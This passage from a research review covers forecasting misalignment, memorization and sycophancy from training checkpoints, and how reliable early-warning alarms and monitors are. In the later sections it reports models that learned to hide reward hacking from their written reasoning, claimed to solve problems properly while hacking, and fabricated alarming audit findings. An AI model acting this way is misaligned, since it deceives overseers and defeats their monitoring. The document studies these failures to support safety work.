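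This is a practical concern because fine-tuning often reduces coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 23 and 27 percentage points in the two worst-affected models. They introduce EMERGE, a benchmark that replaces the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items and excludes those on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior, it reports

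Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2, while a rise from 50% to 70% gives 0.4, because less room was left for the rate to rise.

Rates on the usual eight questions correlated well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84) but were a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also gave a rate of zero but raised the deception score by 0.31.

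Such runs would count as negative in most of the forecasting experiments above, so if an internal monitor flagged one, researchers would record a false alarm even if the monitor had correctly detected a rise in deception. Runs could also be wrongly counted as positive. The model with the largest change also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its wrong answers may reflect lost competence rather than a change in character.

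The two large comparisons also had different results on which models are at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and its misalignment after training on insecure code, and 0.90 after training on medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their most affected model had only 14 billion weights. The range of model sizes may explain part of the difference, since the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from insecure code only above 200 billion. It doesn't explain the medical results, where smaller models were affected too. Forecasters can't yet rely on size to predict how likely a training run is to produce misalignment.

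Domingues and colleagues tested only finished models, with one seed for each combination of model and dataset. Applying their benchmark to successive checkpoints would show whether some behaviors regularly change before others. Deception is a natural candidate for an early sign, because it rose in every model and changed more than any other behavior on nine of the 13 datasets.

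## Memorization and sycophancy in early pretraining checkpoints

The fine-tuning experiments above start from finished chat models, but some traits may form much earlier, while a developer can still change the pretraining data. A forecaster can also predict where a behavior will appear instead of when, such as which texts the finished model will repeat word for word or which questions will lead it to give in to a user. To test whether such predictions are possible, researchers compare an early checkpoint with the finished model on each text or question.

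### Which texts a model will memorize

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, were the first to try to predict which individual texts a large model would memorize. They used early checkpoints and smaller models to predict which training sequences the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would have memorized by the end of training. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

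In the table, precision is the share of predicted sequences that the final model memorized, and recall is the share of the final model's memorized sequences that the prediction included. Compute is relative to the full 12-billion-parameter training run.

| Predictor | Compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B model, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 12B model, later checkpoint | 44% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
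| 12B model, later checkpoint | 72% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Low recall is a serious problem for a developer who wants to keep private text out of a model's answers. If the finished model would memorize 1,000 private records, the developer could use the checkpoint at 16% to identify about 500 of them but would have no warning about the rest. A miss is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes only a harmless record or an inexpensive test run, while a miss can lead to the release of a model that leaks private text. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis. With the corrected figures, Biderman and colleagues concluded that neither method is reliable without a sizable fraction of the full compute.

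Testing a checkpoint also can't show whether the model will memorize text it hasn't seen yet. The researchers therefore suggested putting sensitive text early in the training data, so that developers could test for memorization sooner. This relied on an earlier finding that a text's position doesn't affect whether a model memorizes it. However, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) found in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that memorization does depend on data order, as well as on the learning rate. Moving a text could therefore change whether the model memorizes it, which is what the test is supposed to predict.

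Lesci and colleagues also found that memorization follows similar trends in models of different sizes, so researchers can use a small model to predict how strongly a larger one will memorize at different stages of training. These trends don't show which individual texts the larger model will memorize. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) still list predicting those texts as an open problem for pretraining.

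### Early signs in the loss and gradients

A checkpoint may show signs of memorizing a sequence before it can reproduce the sequence exactly. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied 64 sequences that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized by the end of training and 64 that it had not. At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, a classifier that used only the loss on each sequence distinguished the two groups with 84.4% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 90.6% when they added measures based on gradients, such as how well the update from a sequence aligns with the direction that lowers its own loss.

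These figures overstate how useful the classifier would be in practice, because half of the test sequences were memorized. Suppose a model will memorize 1,000 sequences out of 100,000. If the classifier is right 90.6% of the time on both memorized and non-memorized sequences, it will find 906 of the 1,000 but also wrongly flag about 9,300 others. The classifier was also trained on sequences whose outcome in the finished model was already known, so a developer would have to train it using an earlier, finished model. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that computing the gradient measures for a whole pretraining dataset is infeasible.

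Part of the early signal probably comes from some texts being easy to predict. The loss on rare memorized texts, which appear at most five times in the training data, had already separated from the loss on comparable texts by step 1,000. If the appearances were spread evenly through training, the model would have seen fewer than 4% of these texts by then.

The gradients also suggest why some texts need repetition. Updates from other data tended to undo what the model had learned from frequently repeated texts, so it needed to train on them again. Such updates had little effect on the rare texts that the model memorized.

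Memorization is easier to predict in fine-tuning, where the developer has a trained model to start from and a smaller dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) uses three measures of each text, taken before fine-tuning begins: how well the text compresses, the starting model's loss on it, and how much a single training step on it lowers that loss. The researchers trained a classifier on one completed fine-tuning run to predict memorization from these measures, then used it to rank the texts for a new run by how likely the model is to memorize them.

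The method works least well on chatbot conversations, which may well contain personal information. With a Pythia model, the top-ranked 1% of texts included 95% of the memorized ones in general web text but only 7% in conversations. The model memorized about 4% of the conversations, so even a perfect ranking could have included only about a quarter of the memorized ones in the top 1%. Removing the top-ranked 10% before fine-tuning another model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, reduced the share of conversations that were memorized from 4.9% to 2.9%, compared with 4.5% after removing a random 10%.

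Borkar and colleagues also compared memorized and non-memorized texts that had similar starting losses and responded similarly to the single step. The memorized texts usually shared many more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. A forecast based only on the starting model misses this overlap, but a developer who has the data can count the repeated phrases before training.

### Measuring sycophancy question by question

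A sycophantic model changes its answer to please a user who has offered no new evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured sycophancy at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints come from 30 lineages, each a path from a pretrained model to a released one.

They used 240 short moral stories. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The test has three steps:

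1. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and test both. Every checkpoint therefore starts from the same position.
2. The user states the opposite opinion, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark.
3. The model gives a second verdict.

Capitulation is the probability that the verdict flips after the opposing opinion, minus the probability that it flips after the neutral remark. In the peanut story, the opinion raised the probability of a flip from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 and from 49% to 60% in Meta's Instruct model. Both models were trained from the same pretrained Llama-3.1 model, which has 8 billion weights.

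Averaging the effects over all the stories measures how much the model capitulates. The 240 separate effects form its item map, which shows where it is vulnerable. Two models can have the same average but give in on different questions.

The average often rises before pretraining ends. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of instruction data being introduced late in pretraining. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, capitulation was already present at the first checkpoint measured, while in Apertus 8B it stayed low until fine-tuning. Across 29 lineages, the average typically changed by 0.11, up or down, between the end of pretraining and the released model. An early average may therefore be a rough guide to the released model's average.

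### Separating pressure from indecision

Models also change their verdicts without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B flipped its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. If an early checkpoint and the finished model are unsure about the same stories, their maps may look similar even if they respond to pressure quite differently.

Huang and Cai therefore first predict the final map from the early checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then add the early checkpoint's own map and measure how much the prediction improves on stories left out of the fit:

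I = 1 − (squared error with both) / (squared error with unpressured answers only)

If adding the map reduces the squared error from 100 to 85, I is 0.15. A score of 0 means the early map adds nothing, and the finished model's own map scores 1. The effects are measured in log-odds because if a verdict already flips 95% of the time, that rate can rise by only five percentage points.

Early maps added very little. The score I was below 0.10 in 403 of 405 comparisons between a pretraining checkpoint and a released model. Even these scores overstate how well a forecaster could do, because the researchers fitted the prediction to the finished model's results on the other stories, which aren't available during training.

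The control removes some information that a forecaster could use. In the OLMo-3 7B and Tülu-3 8B lineages, unpressured answers alone sometimes explained 30% to 45% of the variation in the final map. But using those answers to pick the stories on which the model wavered most found none of the stories on which pressure moved Tülu-3's verdicts most, whereas a random choice would have found a fifth of them.

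### Persistence and long-range prediction

Huang and Cai compared every pair among 85 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and found that its map mostly didn't settle before training ended. Across the pretraining runs of the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, the median score for predicting one checkpoint's map from the previous one's was only 0.01 to 0.13.

OLMo-3 7B's vulnerability map was stable late in the second pretraining stage, but this stability did not last into the next stage. The map at step 40,000 predicted the map at step 45,000 with a score of 0.68, and the map at step 45,000 predicted the one at the end of the stage with a score of 0.90. The end-of-stage map then predicted the map at the first checkpoint of the next stage with a score of only 0.09. A developer who saw only the first two scores might have wrongly concluded that the vulnerabilities had stopped changing.

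K2-Horizon's map was more persistent. Late in pretraining, the median score between neighboring checkpoints was 0.60 for the smaller model and 0.43 for the larger one, but these maps still predicted little of the final map.

A map can change slowly and still end up completely different. The table shows two invented runs. In the first, small random changes to the map accumulate, and each checkpoint has a correlation of 0.9 with the next. In the second, half of the variation between questions is permanent and the other half is new noise at each checkpoint.

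| Checkpoints apart | Correlation in the drifting run | Correlation in the noisy run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

Comparing only neighboring checkpoints would make the drifting run look more reliable, although its early map is almost useless for predicting the map 50 checkpoints later. In the noisy run, averaging several early checkpoints would reveal the permanent half. Neither run includes a change of training stage, which can erase a stable pattern at once, as in OLMo-3 7B.

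Memorization in Pythia was much more persistent. About 92% of the sequences memorized by the checkpoint 16% of the way through training were still memorized at the end. The early checkpoint had low recall mainly because the model memorized other sequences later.

### What changes in post-training

After fine-tuning a model, developers usually apply preference optimization, which trains it to favor the better of two answers. In OLMo-3 7B, the final map formed during these two stages. The score I, which covers 13 kinds of user pressure, rose to 0.53 after fine-tuning and 0.92 after preference optimization in the Instruct version, and to 0.89 and then 0.91 in the Think version.

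A model's own earlier checkpoint predicts where it will give in to pressure much better than a sibling, meaning another model trained from the same base. For Tülu-3 8B, the checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for unpressured answers, while a sibling removed 19%. A developer could use the checkpoint to decide which questions to test first. For Tülu-3 70B, 90% of the questions chosen this way were among the fifth on which the released model gave in most, compared with 50% of those chosen using a sibling.

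Five versions of OLMo-3 7B that went straight to reinforcement learning without fine-tuning partly kept the base model's map. The value of I ranged from 0.33 to 0.94 for conversations with plain speaker labels, but from 0.05 to 0.76 in the models' own chat format. This suggests that the usual post-training stages cause much of the change in the map, although the training of these versions also differed in other ways.

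The results cover 240 English stories with two possible verdicts, and a check with factual claims gave similar results. They do not show whether vulnerabilities in longer conversations develop the same way.

### Directions for sycophancy and harmfulness

Internal directions for a trait can form much earlier than the item map. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy in OLMo-3 7B within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These directions are similar to those used to monitor fine-tuning. Adding the early directions to the finished chat model's activations made it express the traits more strongly.

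The directions kept changing. They were similar at neighboring checkpoints, but the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. That is well above chance but far from a match.

An early sycophancy direction shows that the model can represent the trait, but not which questions will trigger it. Huang and Cai tested whether activations contain more of this information than behavior does. Adding activations from the pretrained base model improved predictions of the final map of which questions trigger sycophancy by 0.07 for the OLMo-3 7B models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B models. Activations from unrelated models also improved predictions, by up to 0.11 in some cases, so part of the gain may not be specific to the model's own history.

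Maruyama and Pace studied harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B in an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong. For each of seven categories, such as violence and privacy violations, they calculated the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. These directions seemed to separate the two kinds of request well even in an untrained network, but the separation at early checkpoints fell sharply when the researchers reworded the test requests. This suggests that the early directions mainly reflected particular words.

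The length of the directions stabilized between about steps 100,000 and 200,000. From about step 80,000, a direction taken from one checkpoint could separate harmful from harmless requests at later checkpoints, including those after post-training. But the directions kept rotating, and they shifted markedly when fine-tuning began.

Steering directions taken from checkpoints at about step 100,000 or later could modestly change how often the finished Instruct model refused requests, while earlier ones either had no reliable effect or made its answers incoherent. Maruyama and Pace tested directions from only six checkpoints, so useful ones may have formed somewhat earlier. Steering the model toward harmfulness made it refuse more, probably because it treated more requests as harmful. Refusal is therefore an indirect measure, and these experiments don't show whether an early direction can predict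 which harmful requests the finished model will answer.

Directions taken after post-training had a much stronger effect on refusals, so a developer who monitors harmfulness with a direction from pretraining should recompute it once fine-tuning begins, even if the direction has barely changed over the preceding checkpoints.

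## What a warning must achieve to be worth acting on

An early signal that predicts bad behavior better than chance is not always a good reason to stop a training run. If bad runs are rare, most alarms will come from good runs, and pausing a large run is expensive.

### Base rates

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 training runs go bad, and an alarm sounds in 95% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. It will sound in about 9.5 bad runs and 49.5 good ones, so only 16% of its 59 alarms will be right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

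bs / (bs + (1 − b)q)

where b is the base rate (the share of runs that go bad), s is the share of bad runs the alarm catches, and q is the false-alarm rate. The same alarm would be right 68% of the time if one run in ten went bad, but only 2% of the time if one in a thousand did.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which studies systems that flag suspicious people, calls this the base-rate trap. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the system miss more real cases, which offsets some of the gain.

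Experiments can make a monitor's warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice, because researchers deliberately produce many bad runs. In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, 24 of 36 runs became dangerous. The monitor's error rates imply that nearly half of all checkpoints were dangerous, and that about 98% of the checkpoints it flagged were. If only 1% of all checkpoints were dangerous, the same error rates would mean that about 33% of flagged checkpoints were.

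The same arithmetic applies to answers from a single checkpoint. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes running automatic raters on 50,000 ordinary user prompts and warns that many of the positives are probably false. A rater that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would produce about 500 false positives, while a behavior that occurred once in 10,000 answers would appear only five times.

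People start to ignore alarms that sound too often. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a study of detecting hidden road hazards from sound, a false-alarm limit of 1% per window of recording still led to 58 false alarms per hour. That rate was estimated from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings. A developer who checks many signals at hundreds of checkpoints could have the same problem, even if each check is rarely wrong.

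### The cost of a pause and the cost of a miss

Let C be the loss from pausing a run and M the loss from missing a bad one, and suppose that pausing always prevents the damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability that the run is bad exceeds C/M. An alarm that is right 16% of the time therefore justifies a pause if M is more than about six times C.

These costs also determine how sensitive the alarm should be. The table compares the alarm above with a less sensitive one that catches 60% of bad runs and sounds in 0.5% of good ones. It covers 1,000 runs, 10 of them bad, and gives total costs in units of one pause.

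| Policy | Pauses | Bad runs missed | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strict alarm | 11 | 4 | 51 | 411 |
| Sensitive alarm | 59 | 0.5 | 64 | 109 |
| Pause every run | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The strict alarm is the better of the two if a miss does less harm than about 14 pauses. If a miss does more harm than about 1,900 pauses, the developer should pause every run, because the risk is too high even when the alarm doesn't go off. A developer who fears a catastrophe may therefore benefit more from precautions on every run than from an alarm.

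A pause may not prevent all of the damage. If it worked only half the time, the alarm would have to be right twice as often to justify pausing. The alarm must also come early enough, which ordinary accuracy scores don't measure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms for degenerate responses from language models, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 5%. On one model, Apertus, choosing by AUROC would have meant rejecting the probe that covered the most of the warning window, because two simple rules that needed no training had higher AUROCs.

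### Only one run

These calculations require error rates that the developer of a frontier model usually can't measure. The developer trains the largest model only once, so there are no runs with other random seeds to show how much the timing varies, and no comparable runs where the predicted change never happens to test for false alarms. Earlier models are imperfect substitutes because the architecture, data and rewards change from one model to the next, and Howe's grokking thresholds failed when he applied them to a different task.

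Even if earlier models were comparable, there would be too few of them to estimate an alarm's false-alarm rate well. If the alarm had not gone off in a laboratory's last five good runs, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 good runs without a false alarm. The laboratory would also need to be sure that those runs were good, and its tests may have missed some bad behavior.

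Smaller models are the most obvious substitute because a developer can afford to train many of them. This assumes that the behavior develops in the small models for the same reasons as in the large one, which can fail, as research on reward hacking shows. Anthropic found strong and consistent emergent misalignment after a model learned to reward hack in its production training environments. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently learned to reward hack, but according to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, misalignment did not appear reliably across models or runs. An alarm calibrated on these models might badly misjudge how often reward hacking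 leads to misalignment in a larger one.

A second option is to copy a checkpoint of the large model and continue training the copies on different batches. These branches have the right size and history, but they show only the variation that arises after the split. If the initial weights or early data had already determined the behavior, all the branches would show it, and the forecaster would underestimate how much a new run could differ. Ten branches that each covered 2% of the run would add 20% to its compute.

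Researchers can also use branches to measure a trait that is hard to observe directly. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and OpenAI did this for reward-seeking, the tendency to care about whatever produces the reward instead of the intended task. They branched from different checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned the branches on invented documents describing what the grader liked and what another authority, such as the user, liked. Then they tracked whom the model preferred to please. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find that RLVR had made the model seek reward. If a model lacks a trait, researchers can't use it to estimate how often an alarm would miss that trait.

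A developer can create negative runs by removing the data thought to cause a behavior. The developer has to know which data to remove, and the removal must not affect the signal in other ways. If it does, the alarm may only detect the missing data, much as some grokking signals may detect weight decay. Constructed negative runs can also be too easy to tell from positive runs, as the first ones for induction heads were.

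A good understanding of what makes a trait spread would reduce the need for repeated runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. One simple pressure is easy to check. If answers that show a trait earn more reward than other answers to the same question, training will tend to make the trait more common. But a forecast over many steps would have to assume that this advantage persists, and the advantage may disappear if the model finds a better strategy or the developer changes the reward.

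### Named behaviors and general alarms

A forecaster should name the behavior, the test and the threshold before issuing a warning. Otherwise, people can search the results afterward until they find a change that seems to confirm it. If a developer tests eight behaviors, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the errors are independent, there is a 34% chance of at least one false positive when nothing has changed.

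Many of the signals in the earlier sections don't identify what a model is learning. The local learning coefficient or a spectral gap in the weight updates may show that a model is changing, but not whether it is learning to translate or to deceive, so neither can justify stopping a run by itself.

The best argument for general alarms is that most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, so a developer who monitors only named behaviors will miss the others. A general alarm that triggers more tests instead of a pause can also be useful without being very accurate. Suppose the developer follows each of the 59 alarms in the first example with a test that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the test's errors are unrelated to the alarm's, about 11 runs will fail the test, and 78% of those will be bad. Together, the alarm and the test still catch 8.5 of the 10 bad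 runs.

The alarm and the test may well make related errors, however. If both respond to a change in writing style, the test will repeat the alarm's mistakes. The tests also cover only behaviors that someone has thought of, so an alarm about an unfamiliar danger could lead to a clean result and false reassurance. Training also includes many harmless changes, such as the formation of induction heads and every planned change of data or learning rate. Most of these must not trigger a general alarm if it is to avoid constant extra testing, and nobody has measured how often one would sound during a frontier run.

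General alarms therefore seem most useful for deciding when to save extra checkpoints and run tests earlier than planned. Both are much less disruptive than a pause, so a developer can accept many more false alarms. The absence of an alarm should not be a reason to skip scheduled tests, because a harmful behavior may develop without a large change in the signal.

### When the warning signal becomes a training target

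A signal can stop working if training rewards the model for hiding it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small run that was not part of any production model, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in the model's reasoning became 61% less common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and mentioned ones would have fallen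 from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a small improvement when there was actually more hacking.

In a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from only two runs. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, recounts a similar effect that OpenAI had found earlier. When OpenAI rewarded models for hacking but punished them for reasoning about it explicitly, they learned to hack in ways that its monitors missed.

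Written reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalizes it for mentioning hacks. Black and colleagues added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original answers. The models still learned to hack, but claimed in their reasoning to be solving the problem properly. Internal signals could fail similarly. If a developer penalized movement along a sycophancy direction, the model might learn to be sycophantic through other directions, and the monitor would wrongly indicate that the penalty had worked.

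Developers can also weaken a test without using it as a reward. *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticizes a process in which a laboratory runs the same tests on many checkpoints and adjusts training until most of them pass. Suppose a bad model passes a test by luck 10% of the time. If the developer tries ten bad versions and the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Keeping some tests out of all training decisions until the end would preserve their value as evidence.

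A detector rewarded for raising alarms can learn to raise false ones. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings looked, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings. Comparing pairs of investigations gave a more reliable reward, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no planted behavior to keep false positives low.

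### What laboratories do with checkpoints

Laboratories already test models during training. Most of the results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 come from the final checkpoint, but the company's judgment about catastrophic risk also draws on several earlier checkpoints and on "trends observed during training". Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page describes protocols for detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life. Both practices can reveal a problem before release, but neither requires predicting how a later checkpoint will behave.

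Outside evaluators have also begun to work earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some of the most serious risks, because companies may use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages one specific behavior, a model's attempts to subvert its own or its successors' alignment or controls. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that limits on access may prevent a definite finding.

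Some developers have published trends from within a single training run. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued. A forecaster could extrapolate this trend, but the paper reports only on checkpoints that already existed.

In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In its risk report for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes. As with Google's accidental penalty, a forecaster could not have predicted the effect of a new training error from checkpoints that came before it.

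Unclear thresholds make it harder to judge whether such assessments give early warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's next system card doesn't make clear what biological test result would have led to a different decision. He also doubts that the method will catch a sudden advance before it happens.

No laboratory appears to have published a forecast of a named unwanted behavior based on a model's training dynamics, though doing so would require only a small change from current practice. Suppose a developer finds 4% misaligned answers at a checkpoint 60% of the way through a run. To turn this result into a forecast, the developer would need to record a prediction before training continues, for instance that the final rate on the same test will be between 3% and 7%. Testing the final checkpoint would show whether the prediction was right and whether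 it was more accurate than assuming the rate would stay at 4%. Recording such predictions would take almost no effort and would gradually build a track record across models, although changes in the training recipe would still make the results hard to compare.
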